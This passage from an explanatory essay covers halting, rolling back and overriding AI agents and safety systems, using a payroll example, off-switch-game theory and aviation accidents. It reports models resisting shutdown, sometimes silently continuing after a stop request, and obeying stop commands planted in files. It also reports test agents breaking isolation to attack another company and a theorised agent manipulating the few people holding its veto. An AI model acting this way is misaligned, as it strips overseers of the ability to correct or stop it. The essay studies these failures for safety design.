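| Interfaces to tools and services | Access to a particular tool | The program, which may retry or find another route | The company using the agent |
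| The program's server | The program on that server | The model, and any copy of the program started elsewhere | The company or its cloud operator |
| The model's servers | Answers to the program's requests | The program, with tool requests already under way | The model's provider |
| The processors | Access to computing hardware | Chips already in use, if the only control is on buying them | The chip maker or a regulator |
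| The power supply | The equipment it feeds | Everything outside that equipment | The utility or data centre |

In the payroll example, the model may already have given the program a list of all 400 accounts. If the provider then cuts off the model, the program can keep working through the list. If the company blocks the connection to the bank instead, the agent might try to send the details by email. Cutting the power stops the local equipment, but it may corrupt the logs that show which 150 accounts the agent registered.

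None of these halts restores Friday's payments. The old payroll system has recorded the cancellation and, because it is working properly, will carry it out. The emails are already in the employees' inboxes, and the registrations are in the bank's database. Halting the agent prevents it from doing more, but doesn't undo what it has already done on other people's computers.

Perez does not claim the list is complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another in a test communicated through a shared store of software components, and about 700 of them attacked the company Hugging Face. The shared store was a seventh place to intervene. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion on its own side without knowing its source, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents.

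The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), describes responsibility for managing agents as spread across developers, the companies that use them, cloud providers and open-source projects. The payroll manager should probably block the tools first, because her company controls them and they turn the model's output into payments and emails. She can then stop the program, but should leave the power on to preserve the logs.

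### Four ways to leave the payroll

Stopping at once keeps the agent from making further mistakes, which matters because the manager has just found one. But unless somebody acts before Friday, 400 people will go unpaid.

The agent could instead finish its current step and register the other 250 accounts. This would leave the bank's records tidy, but neither system would pay anyone, so the end of a step is not necessarily a safe place to pause. If the manager let the agent continue through step 5, everyone would get paid, but at least one payment would be wrong.

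#### Rolling back

Databases have long been able to undo half-finished work. They group changes that belong together into a *transaction*, such as subtracting money from one account and adding it to another. The database writes each change to a log before altering the stored data. If a crash interrupts the transfer, the database uses the log to *roll back* the transaction, restoring the old balances so that money cannot leave one account without reaching the other.

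A *checkpoint* is a saved state from which work can restart. After a crash, a database starts from its last checkpoint and uses its log to redo finished transactions and undo unfinished ones. An agent's checkpoint would similarly record what the agent had done and planned to do next.

The payroll move is hard to treat as one transaction because it involves two payroll systems, a bank and an email service. All four would have to keep their changes provisional for hours, and an email service cannot take back a message that someone has read.

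#### Compensating for what cannot be undone

For tasks like this, database engineers use *compensating transactions*, which are new actions that offset earlier ones. They call a task built this way a *saga*. Each step Tᵢ has a prepared compensation Cᵢ. If the task stops after step k, the system runs the compensations in reverse order:

T₁, T₂, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₂, C₁.

| Step | Compensation | What may remain |
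|---|---|---|
| Copy the records | Delete the copies | Copies that somebody has already exported |
| Email the employees | Send a correction | Some confusion |
| Cancel Friday's payments | Reinstate them from a saved list | Nothing, if the bank's deadline has not passed |
| Register the accounts | Remove the registrations | Very little |
| Send the payments | Recover the money or adjust next month's pay | Hardship for anyone paid too little |
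| Delete the old records | Restore a backup | Loss of changes made since the backup |

Compensating for a step can be a poor substitute for undoing it. If a wrong payment makes an employee miss her rent, correcting the payment a month later does not put her back where she started.

Compensations can also come too late. Suppose the bank accepts Friday's payments until 5 p.m. on Thursday, and reinstating them takes half an hour. If the agent is stopped at 4:40 p.m., the staff can't reinstate the payments in time. Even if it is stopped somewhat earlier, they don't have time to undo its steps in strict reverse order. They should reinstate the payments first and remove the 150 registrations afterwards, since the registrations do no harm in the meantime.

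As with the braking car, the agent should enter a dangerous stretch only if the fallback would still work at the end of it. If two hours pass between cancelling the old payments and sending the new ones, the agent must start cancelling by 2:30 p.m. to leave half an hour for reinstating the old ones.

The agent could shorten the dangerous stretch by registering the accounts before cancelling anything, so that only ten minutes separate the cancellation from the new payments. In a six-hour job, a stop at a random moment would then fall in that gap one time in 36 instead of one in three. Both figures are probably too low, because problems during the switch are a reason to intervene. The agent could also send the email after the payments and leave the old records alone until next month.

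#### Approval and cleaning up

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a person check agents' financial transactions, messages and code before they affect real systems. The payroll manager could then catch the wrong salary before anyone received it. But if the agent asks for approval after cancelling the old payments, a slow reply prolongs the dangerous gap before the new ones are in place, much as Waymo's cars blocked the road while they waited for remote staff. The agent should ask before it cancels anything, and the approval should cover both the cancellation and the new payments.

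The agent shouldn't run the compensations if the manager suspects that it is faulty, and it can't if she has revoked its credentials. A separate program with its own access should therefore hold the saved payment list and the instructions for restoring it. According to Perez, many deployed agents still lack rollback or similar safeguards.

### Plans that include their own cancellation

Alignment theorists have considered having an agent prepare for cancellation as part of its plan. In *Abortable plans* (2016), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines an AI that builds self-replicating nanomachines to paint a car pink. Pressing a shutdown button stops the AI, but the nanomachines may carry on. An AI with an *abort* button would have built them so that a single instruction at any time made them all destroy themselves. Together, the half-finished plan and its cancellation should affect the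 world as little as possible.

Software agents can leave similar things running, such as scheduled jobs or other agents they have started. If the payroll agent had already scheduled Friday's payments in the new system, shutting down the agent would not cancel them. Under an abortable plan, the agent would keep a list of these jobs and a way to cancel each one. It would also save the old payment list before cancelling anything, and delay or avoid steps it could not reverse.

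This works for the payroll because the starting point was safe. But suppose an agent is removing an intruder from a hospital's network and has disconnected two of three infected servers. To cancel the plan with the least overall effect, the agent would reconnect them, but the intruder would then regain both and might know that the hospital had noticed. Leaving them disconnected would be safer, unless the wards urgently needed them.

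Low impact is therefore the wrong goal for a task meant to prevent harm. The plan needs a safe state for each stage, which may be the starting point, the finished job or something in between. Yudkowsky's more useful requirement, which Simplex also imposes, is that a way out be ready before the agent acts.

### A timer instead of a button

In *A list of core AI safety problems*, David Dalrymple suggests giving AI systems a shutdown timer instead of a shutdown button. The system runs for a limited period and then shuts down, so people can regularly change course. The timer also weakens the incentive to acquire power, because any power the system gains is useful only until the time runs out.

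A simple version relies on a large penalty. Suppose that the payroll agent has six hours and can earn between 0 and 10 points an hour, so it can earn at most 60. The designers take away 6,000 points if it is still running when the time is up. If q is the chance that this happens, the agent's expected total is at most

60 − 6,000q.

An agent that is certain to shut down on time gets at least 0, so an agent that maximises its total will choose a plan for which q is at most 1%. The argument assumes that the agent can shut down with certainty, and that training has produced an agent that maximises this total.

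Nobody has to press a shutdown button, so the agent cannot gain by manipulating the person who would press it. The agent also knows the deadline in advance and can plan around it. But the penalty depends only on whether the agent is still running after the deadline. An agent that cancels the old payments and then switches itself off on time avoids the penalty, even though 400 people will go unpaid. If restoring the payments would take ten minutes past the deadline, the penalty gives the agent a strong reason not to restore them.

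The designers could fix this by redefining a proper shutdown, so that the agent would avoid the penalty only if it was off and exactly one system was set to pay everyone on Friday. The agent would then have a reason not to start switching systems without enough time to finish or reverse the switch. The designers would still need a separate program to restore the payments, because a fault at the bank could disrupt even a carefully scheduled switch.

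A timer also doesn't help a manager who discovers a wrong salary two hours before the timer runs out, and the agent may still have a reason to avoid being stopped early. A timer therefore works better alongside a stop button than in place of one.

Perez describes proposals for something similar in hardware, where processors would keep running only if somebody regularly renewed their authorisation. If a renewal failed, the processors running a popular model could stop in the middle of many customers' tasks at once.

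### How often do agents ignore a stop?

According to Perez, models from several companies have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, though researchers at Google DeepMind have replied that unclear instructions may explain this behaviour. For a task like the payroll move, it would also help to know whether an agent's response to shutdown depends on how much of the task it has completed.

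*ShutdownMod* tests this with recordings of agents at work. The researchers cut a recording at a chosen point, insert a shutdown request and ask a model to respond as if it were in the middle of the task. The model can stop, postpone the stop, refuse or check the request's digital signature. They used 50 tasks or sessions from each of three collections: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) and SWE-chat (conversations with real developers). They tested seven models with six kinds of request at ten points per task, for a total of 63,000 tests.

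The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat. Qwen 3.8 27B, a model whose weights anyone can download, had the highest rate in any collection, 11.7% on Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. In most failures on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, the model issued its next command without saying it was refusing, so an operator who watched only for explicit refusals would have missed them.

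The effect of the stop request's position in the recording varied by dataset. On SWE-bench, failures rose from 0.3% early in the recording to 1.2% near the end, and some models explained that they had nearly finished. On Terminal-Bench, the rate peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Much of the early resistance came from Qwen, which often found the requests suspicious. The rate on SWE-chat hardly changed. A company therefore can't assume that a model that stops promptly at the start of a task will also do so near the end.

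On SWE-chat, about 61% of the failures came after the model had checked the request's signature and learned that it was genuine. Some of these may have been simple mistakes in choosing a response, since in nearly a fifth of all SWE-chat failures the model agreed to stop but chose the option to postpone.

These rates are low, but the researchers blocked the models' commands, so the test could not show whether a stop would leave a real system half changed. That is what the payroll manager most needs to know. A model that stopped immediately after cancelling Friday's payments would count as compliant, while one that asked for a minute to restore them would count as a failure, just like one that ignored the request. This scoring makes sense, since an agent that chooses when to stop can keep putting it off. But a person then has to choose the stopping point, for example by having one command for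 an immediate halt and another for a halt at the next safe point.

### Stops from strangers

The agent from the first section that obeyed a stranger had identified its owner mainly by his display name and the tone of his messages. False stop requests can also appear in documents. *ShutdownMod* hid shutdown requests in files and database results that the models read during their tasks, and the correct response was to carry on. The table compares these tests with genuine requests on Terminal-Bench. In the tests shown in the last two columns, the models had no way to check signatures.

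| Model | Ignored a genuine stop, signature check available | Ignored a genuine stop, no check | Obeyed a planted stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

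Without a signature check, models that readily obeyed genuine requests tended to obey planted ones too. DeepSeek did fairly well at obeying genuine requests and rejecting planted ones, but 32 trials are too few to say how well. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the genuine requests when it couldn't check them and none when it could, so its refusals look more like caution than resistance. Qwen could check signatures but seldom did when it thought a request was suspicious.

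Perez concludes that checking and carrying out a stop command should not depend on the agent. The company would send a signed command to the program that controls the agent's tools. The program would verify the command and stop forwarding the model's requests. Each command should also carry a unique number and an expiry time, so that an attacker could not copy a genuine stop command and send it again later.

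A stop command should only stop the agent. In the stranger's case, most of the damage came from deleting files and giving him administrator rights, neither of which was needed to halt the agent. Even a simple halt can do harm if an attacker sends it just after the agent has cancelled Friday's payments.

How much proof to demand therefore depends on how safe the stop is. Suppose that ignoring a genuine stop would cost 100 hours of work, obeying a false one would cost F hours, and p is the chance that a command is genuine. Obeying is better if

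100p > (1 − p)F.

If the agent can halt at a safe point and a false stop wastes only one hour, it should obey any stop command with more than about a 1% chance of being genuine. If a false stop wastes 50 hours, the threshold rises to one in three. A company that makes its agents safer to stop can therefore let more people stop them, as transit authorities do with escalators. It could let any employee pause the payroll agent at the next safe point, but require a signed command for an immediate halt.

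### Resuming after a mistaken stop

Suppose the payroll manager learns that the salary was right after all, because the employee had recently received a raise. The agent's last checkpoint shows that it has cancelled the old payments and registered 150 accounts. Meanwhile, a clerk has reinstated the old payments by hand. If the agent continues from its checkpoint, both systems will pay on Friday, and 400 people will receive their salaries twice.

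A checkpoint saves the agent's record of the world, but the world may have changed since the stop. Before the agent resumes, it or a separate program should check that record against the payroll systems and the bank. It should also confirm that the agent's permissions are still valid and that nobody has changed the task.

A halt may leave the outcome of some actions unknown. If it came after the program sent a payment but before the bank replied, repeating the payment could pay someone twice, and skipping it could leave them unpaid. Software engineers give each payment a unique reference number so that the bank can reject a second request with the same number. This makes a retry safe within one system, but it would not catch the clerk's mistake if the old and new systems numbered their payments differently.

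The latest checkpoint may also contain the fault that led to the stop. If the salary really had been wrong, the error would have entered during the first step and been saved in every later checkpoint. If an instruction hidden in a file had misled the agent, its saved memory might still contain that instruction. In such cases the company should go back to a checkpoint from before the fault, or start a new agent with only the facts staff have confirmed. But if the stop was a mistake, the company can resume from the latest checkpoint once someone has compared it with the current records. Staff need intact logs to tell which case they face.

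Perez reports that Anthropic brought back its two withdrawn models in stages, after it had trained a filter to block the known way around their safeguards and the government had validated the fix. The payroll manager could likewise have the new system pay five employees and check the amounts before it pays the rest. If the bank's deadline leaves no time for that, she can let the old system make Friday's payments and finish the move next month, as long as the agent has not yet deleted the old records.

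## When should people be able to overrule a safety system that outperforms them?

The payroll manager lost some work when she stopped an agent that had made no mistake, but overruling a safety system by mistake can kill people. The better the system is, the more likely any particular override is to be a mistake, because fewer of the system's actions are wrong. It may still be right to let people overrule the system, because its few remaining errors may be the worst ones, and a person may notice something the system can't detect.

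### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a robot whose only goal is to do what is best for a human, but which doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human. The human knows U, while the robot can only estimate it. The robot has three options:

- act at once, which yields U
- switch itself off, which yields 0
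- propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0).

A rational human allows the action only if U is positive. Waiting therefore yields U when the action is good and 0 when it is bad, so it is never worse than acting at once or switching off. For example, if the action is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, acting at once is worth 2 on average, switching off 0, and waiting 5.

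The robot gains by waiting because it learns something about U from the human's decision. It would learn nothing from a lightning strike that disabled it, so it has a reason to protect itself from lightning but not from the human. If the robot is already certain of U, it learns nothing from the human's decision either, and any chance of human error becomes a reason not to wait.

The model assumes that asking the human takes no time and has no drawbacks, and that the human is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself. Neth adds in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) that an AI might not value learning at all, and that one that does might not be certain to learn what people want. Carey and Everitt prove that a value-learning agent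 will shut down when it should, but their proof requires, among other conditions, that the person never requests shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows everything the person has observed.

### When the human makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler cannot judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the toddler an off switch.

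Most people are better judges than a toddler, but they still make mistakes. Suppose that an action is worth 10 with probability 0.9 and −10 otherwise, and that the human judges it correctly with probability q. Acting at once is worth

0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8.

If the robot waits, the human allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 1.

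Waiting is better only if q is above 0.9. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as here, the human has to be right more often than the robot.

Now suppose that the bad outcome is −1,000. Acting at once is worth 9 − 100 = −91, switching off is worth 0, and waiting is worth

9q − 100(1 − q) = 109q − 100.

Waiting for the human's decision now beats acting even if the human is right only one time in ten, but it beats switching off only if the human is right more than about 91.7% of the time. With so much at stake, the robot should never act without permission, and it should stay off if the only person it can ask is less reliable than that.

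These figures are based on a case where switching off does no harm, but switching off a protective system often does. The next table uses the first example again, where the bad outcome is worth −10, and changes only the value of stopping.

| Value of stopping | How often the human must be right for waiting to beat acting |
|---|---|
| −5 (people lose protection) | 96.4% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 5 (a good fallback takes over) | 75% |

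As with the payroll agent, more people can have the power to stop a system when stopping it is safer. For example, a hospital that keeps its older filter in good condition can let less expert staff overrule the AI filter.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't distinguish between missing a bad action and blocking a good one. Suppose that stopping is again worth 0, and that one reviewer catches only half of the bad actions but blocks just 1% of the good ones. Waiting for her is worth 8.41, which is better than acting. Waiting for a reviewer who catches 95% of the bad actions but blocks 15% of the good ones is worth 7.6, which is worse than acting. When a system is usually right, a reviewer is useful only if she lets most of its actions through.

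Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| P(C).

Here π′ measures how much more likely the human is to allow an action when its value rises slightly, and P(C) is the probability that the human reverses the robot's best guess. If the human presses the switch at random, π′ is zero and waiting can only make the outcome worse. Greater uncertainty in the robot (a larger σ) generally favours waiting. Designers could therefore encourage waiting by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but it would then do less useful work, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

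### Should a robot disobey a bad order?

In the off-switch game the human decides only once. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives a series of orders and gradually infers from them what the human wants. The paper proves that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it does better by sometimes disobeying, and eventually it follows an order only when the order is right. The worse the human's judgement, the more the robot gains from disobeying in the long run, although bad orders also slow its learning.

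This result depends on the robot having a good model of what people care about. In simulations, robots whose models left out some relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that obeyed blindly. For example, a hospital's filter might learn the value of blocking attacks but have no measure of delays to care. If a nurse releases a blocked scan because a patient is waiting for surgery, the filter can only treat the release as a mistake. Simulated robots whose models included irrelevant extra features erred towards obedience and still outperformed blindly obedient robots.

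Milli and colleagues suggest a trial period in which the robot obeys every order but records what it would have done otherwise. With the learning method they recommend, a robot should nearly always agree with the first order it receives. If its records show frequent disagreement at that stage, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models improve.

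*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether a value-learning robot's disobedience is a feature or a bug. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argued that it can be a bug, because the system may be wrong about its own goal. His example is a robot choosing between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that a sign error by the programmers makes the robot value the −50 outcome at +54. A robot with this error always takes the risky action, whatever the human orders, because no order can reveal an error in the formula the robot uses to interpret orders.

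The disaster happens in 5% of cases and subtracts 2.5 from the expected total, which is more than the human can gain in all the other cases together. Adding a shutdown command does not help if the robot decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action, shut the robot down if it ignores the order, and expect 0.9. But the problem returns if the robot can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey therefore prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component, because people need it most when the rest of the system is wrong.

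Overconfidence causes a similar problem without any programming error. Suppose a filter estimates a 99% chance that its action is good, the true chance is 80%, and staff judge correctly 95% of the time. If a good action gains 10 and a bad one loses 10, the filter calculates an expected value of 9.8 for acting and 9.4 for waiting for staff to decide, so it acts. The true values are 6 and 7.5, so waiting would have been better. A system's own estimate of its reliability therefore can't determine whether people may overrule it. That decision needs evidence from outside the system, such as a record of how often it and the staff have been right.

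A robot that has no doubts may have a reason to influence the people who can stop it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that if the human is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch working only if it has some uncertainty. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, considers an agent that truly values human welfare but sees no benefit in being corrected. Harming everyone would defeat its goal, but only a few people hold the veto, so the agent would count manipulating them as little harm. A filter of this kind might send reassuring reports to the three people who can switch it off, and its off switch would still work but nobody would ever use it. Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects people to correct its mistakes.

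### Making deference the first priority

Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), removes the calculation of whether waiting is worthwhile. The agent has five goals in strict order: wait for the human's approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects, and do its task. The designers give each goal a weight, α₁ to α₅, and one of the conditions on the weights is

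α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅,

where B is the most that the task can gain or lose. No amount of success at the task can then make up for acting without approval. The agent waits even if the human is unreliable or knows less than it does.

In the first example above, with a human who is right 80% of the time, waiting is worth 7 instead of 8, so deferring loses little. When the bad outcome is −1,000, waiting for the same human is worth −12.8, while switching off is worth 0. Nayebi's agent would still wait, because its first goal penalises switching itself off as much as acting without permission. This penalty prevents the agent from abandoning its task at will, but it also makes the agent ask for permission when switching off without asking would be safest.

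Nayebi proves that an agent can meet the conditions for corrigibility in a single decision and still leave people worse off on average. As in Carey and Everitt's theorem, his agent is beneficial if the human is vigilant and stopping does no harm on average. For a series of decisions, the guarantee of benefit also requires that even the worst expected result be at least as good as the best possible result of one step, which few real tasks would satisfy.

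### What if the machine knows something the human doesn't?

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete a user's files. Only the user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows whether the code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

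| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with version 1 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average, and a user with version 2 should agree. The average result over all four combinations is then 1. The best policy is for the assistant to run old code without asking and ask only about new code, which raises the average to 1.75. This policy bypasses the user half the time, even though the user is perfectly rational.

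If the assistant can tell the user which code it has, the user can refuse both bad combinations, and the average rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove that if either side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can make every decision without loss. It is therefore often better to give people the system's information than to give the system the last word. But the system has to share all of it, because they also show that limited communication, or giving the human more information, can make the best assistant bypass the human more often. In an emergency there may be no time to communicate.

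### The collision at Überlingen

Late on 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 passenger jet and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet (11,000 metres) near Überlingen, in southern Germany. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and coordinates with their own TCAS units, so that it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. The crews had less than a minute:

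- 50 seconds before the collision, both systems warned of traffic.
- At 43 seconds, the air traffic controller told the Tupolev to descend quickly.
- At 36 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.
- At 29 seconds, the controller repeated his instruction.
- At 8 seconds, TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster.

According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the Boeing's crew began to respond to TCAS within about two seconds. The Tupolev's crew had already started to descend. One of them pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down. Learmount notes in FlightGlobal that the controller's second call may have confirmed their decision. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official German investigation, records that all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

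The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Either source of advice would probably have kept them apart if both crews had followed it. If both had followed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. If neither aircraft had carried TCAS, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level, and the Tupolev, which was at 34,890 feet when they collided, would have passed about 1,100 feet below it.

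FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the Tupolev's crew did not tell the controller about the instruction to climb. TCAS, by contrast, had coordinated the two aircraft's manoeuvres. The investigators faulted Swiss air traffic control and ambiguous procedures for using TCAS, as well as the crew. They described TCAS as a last line of defence and, as FlightGlobal quotes them, concluded that its design "provides only one procedure" after an advisory, which is to follow it.

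Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, says these advisories take precedence over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground. The rule puts a machine ahead of a controller who usually sees much more of the traffic. This makes sense because, in the last half minute, that wider view matters less than having both crews follow the same plan. Pilots still fly the manoeuvre, so the rule works only if they all know and trust it.

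### Pilots with seconds to spare

The fighter jets' ground-collision system, Auto GCAS, goes further and flies the manoeuvre itself. According to US Air Force figures, flying an intact aircraft into the ground had accounted for about a quarter of F-16 losses and three quarters of F-16 pilots' deaths. The Air Force introduced the system in 2014 and has since credited it with saving more than ten pilots. Counting a save means judging what would otherwise have happened, but there is little doubt when the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, like the student over Arizona.

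Auto GCAS overrides the pilot, but an alert pilot who knows it is wrong can still cancel the manoeuvre. This works because Auto GCAS acts so late that a pilot who has not yet pulled up is probably unconscious, disoriented or looking elsewhere, and waiting for approval would use up the remaining time.

Airline pilots have more time when they decide whether to abandon a landing. Airlines set limits in advance for speed, height and alignment. An approach outside these limits at a given height is called unstable, and the crew is supposed to go around, which means climbing away and trying again. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017) found that crews do this in only about 3% of unstable approaches. It also cited an analysis which found that deciding to go around could have prevented 83% of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway.

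Here the pilots overrule a rule instead of a machine. They are usually competent, and most unstable approaches end in a safe landing. But crews take each safe landing as evidence that the limit was too strict, and the rare accident comes too late to correct them. Climbing away also carries some risk, so the ideal rate of doing so may be below 100%, though it is surely well above 3%. People who overrule a cautious safety system can likewise be right nearly every time and still increase the overall danger.

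### Judges, doctors and the average override

Researchers can measure overrides best when many people make similar decisions with the same advice. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large US city who could override an algorithm's recommendations on whether to release defendants before trial. Because the court assigned cases more or less at random, the researchers could compare judges who had received similar defendants.

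90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to override at random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm. These judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking details of a case. Banning overrides would therefore improve the average decision but lose the contribution of the best judges. However, the comparison measures only misconduct before trial, and a judge may have other legitimate reasons for a decision.

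*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Adding a person to a better-performing AI tended to reduce performance, while adding AI to a better-performing person tended to improve it. The losses occurred mainly in tasks that required a decision, and overriding a safety system is a decision.

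In one experiment, people could identify fake hotel reviews 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The people who did worse at the task than the AI were probably also worse at recognising when to trust it.

Most of these experiments did not involve safety systems, and their participants often had little training or reason to care about the result. Later work with doctors found a similar problem. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those with access to the AI model GPT-4 scored a median of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. The written cases favoured the AI because they already contained the relevant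 findings, which somebody in a clinic would first have to notice.

People and AI can do better together when the AI changes how people spend their time. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 105,000 women, an AI system rated each scan's risk and sent the highest-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that this approach found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual double reading, and that radiologists read 44% fewer scans. The radiologists still decided whom to call back.

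### When pilots needed to overrule the machine

MCAS, a system on Boeing's 737 MAX, automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS repeatedly on Lion Air flight 610. The crew brought the nose back up more than 20 times before they lost control, and all 189 people on board died. A faulty reading also triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

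A rule that pilots should always follow the automation would have been disastrous here. MCAS could not recognise that its sensor was wrong, but the pilots could detect the error because they had other instruments and could feel the nose going down. They had little chance to work out the cause, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and several misleading warnings sounded at once. The US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. One of Boeing's own test pilots had needed more than ten seconds in a simulator and considered the result catastrophic.

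Pilots did override MCAS successfully once, the day before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft. With help from an off-duty pilot, they switched off the power to the motor that MCAS was using to move the horizontal tail, and they landed safely. The Ethiopian crew used the same switches, but these also disabled the pilots' own electric control of the tail. The aircraft was flying too fast for them to adjust the tail by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

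The switch had stopped the faulty system but also weakened the fallback. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and can never push harder than the pilots can pull. The last change matters most for overrides because pilots can keep control without first identifying the fault.

### Who should have the last word?

A general ranking of human and machine performance is not enough to assign authority, because the same person may be right to overrule one system and wrong to overrule another. In a few seconds, a person can carry out a practised response but can seldom work out who is right. If two people or machines might give conflicting orders in that time, somebody has to decide in advance whose order prevails. When there are hours or days to decide, as in a bail hearing, the system can explain its recommendation and a second person can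 review the override.

Information matters more than general skill, so an override is most likely to help when it rests on a fact that the system lacks. TCAS had data on the Boeing's manoeuvre that the controller did not have, while the 737's pilots had readings that MCAS did not use. A nurse who has just spoken to the doctor who sent a blocked scan has information about that message that the filter lacks. But if she releases the scan because it looks harmless, she is repeating an assessment that the filter probably does better. The hospital could therefore require a reason for each release and check later which kinds of reasons were usually right.

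Somebody also has to be able to detect the system's error. This is hard if they see only its conclusion, since a wrong risk score looks much like a right one. An independent sensor or a second program can help, as long as it doesn't share the fault. The person also needs to know how often the system is wrong, or they will find it hard to tell a convincing false alarm from a real failure.

People who cannot judge a system's individual actions may still be able to judge its record. No passenger or regulator could have overruled MCAS in flight, but after the second crash, aviation authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide. They had evidence from two accidents, and passengers could fly in other aircraft or not travel. The power to withdraw a system is therefore worth keeping even where overriding its individual actions would usually do harm. At the hospital, a night technician might be allowed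 to release one message after telephoning its sender. Only the security team would be able to switch off the AI filter, after reviewing its record and with the older filter ready to take over.

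## What happens when a system others rely on is switched off?

Authorities could ground the 737 MAX because passengers had other ways to travel. But people's ability to manage without a system can change over time. A protective system that was safe to switch off in its first week may be dangerous to switch off three years later, even if its code has not changed.

### How dependence builds up

Suppose the hospital installed its AI filter three years ago. At first, stopping it would have caused only 30 patient-hours of expected delay a day, because the older filter had current rules and a team that knew how to run it. Since then the team has left and nobody has updated the rules regularly. The wards have also moved prescriptions and operating schedules onto the network, so a successful attack now does twice as much damage. The last column shows what would have happened if the hospital had looked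 after the older filter.

| After the AI filter stops | At installation | Three years later, fallback neglected | Three years later, fallback maintained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily chance of a successful attack | 1 in 500 | 1 in 300 | 1 in 500 |
| Patient-hours lost per attack | 12,000 | 24,000 | 24,000 |
| Expected delay from attacks | 24 hours a day | 80 hours a day | 48 hours a day |
| Confusion during the switch | 6 hours a day | 12 hours a day | 6 hours a day |
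| Total | 30 hours a day | 92 hours a day | 54 hours a day |

A stop that once easily met the first section's fixed limit of 70 hours a day now exceeds it. The hospital can't do much about the damage an attack causes without giving up useful things it has put on the network. But maintaining the fallback would have kept the stop within the limit.

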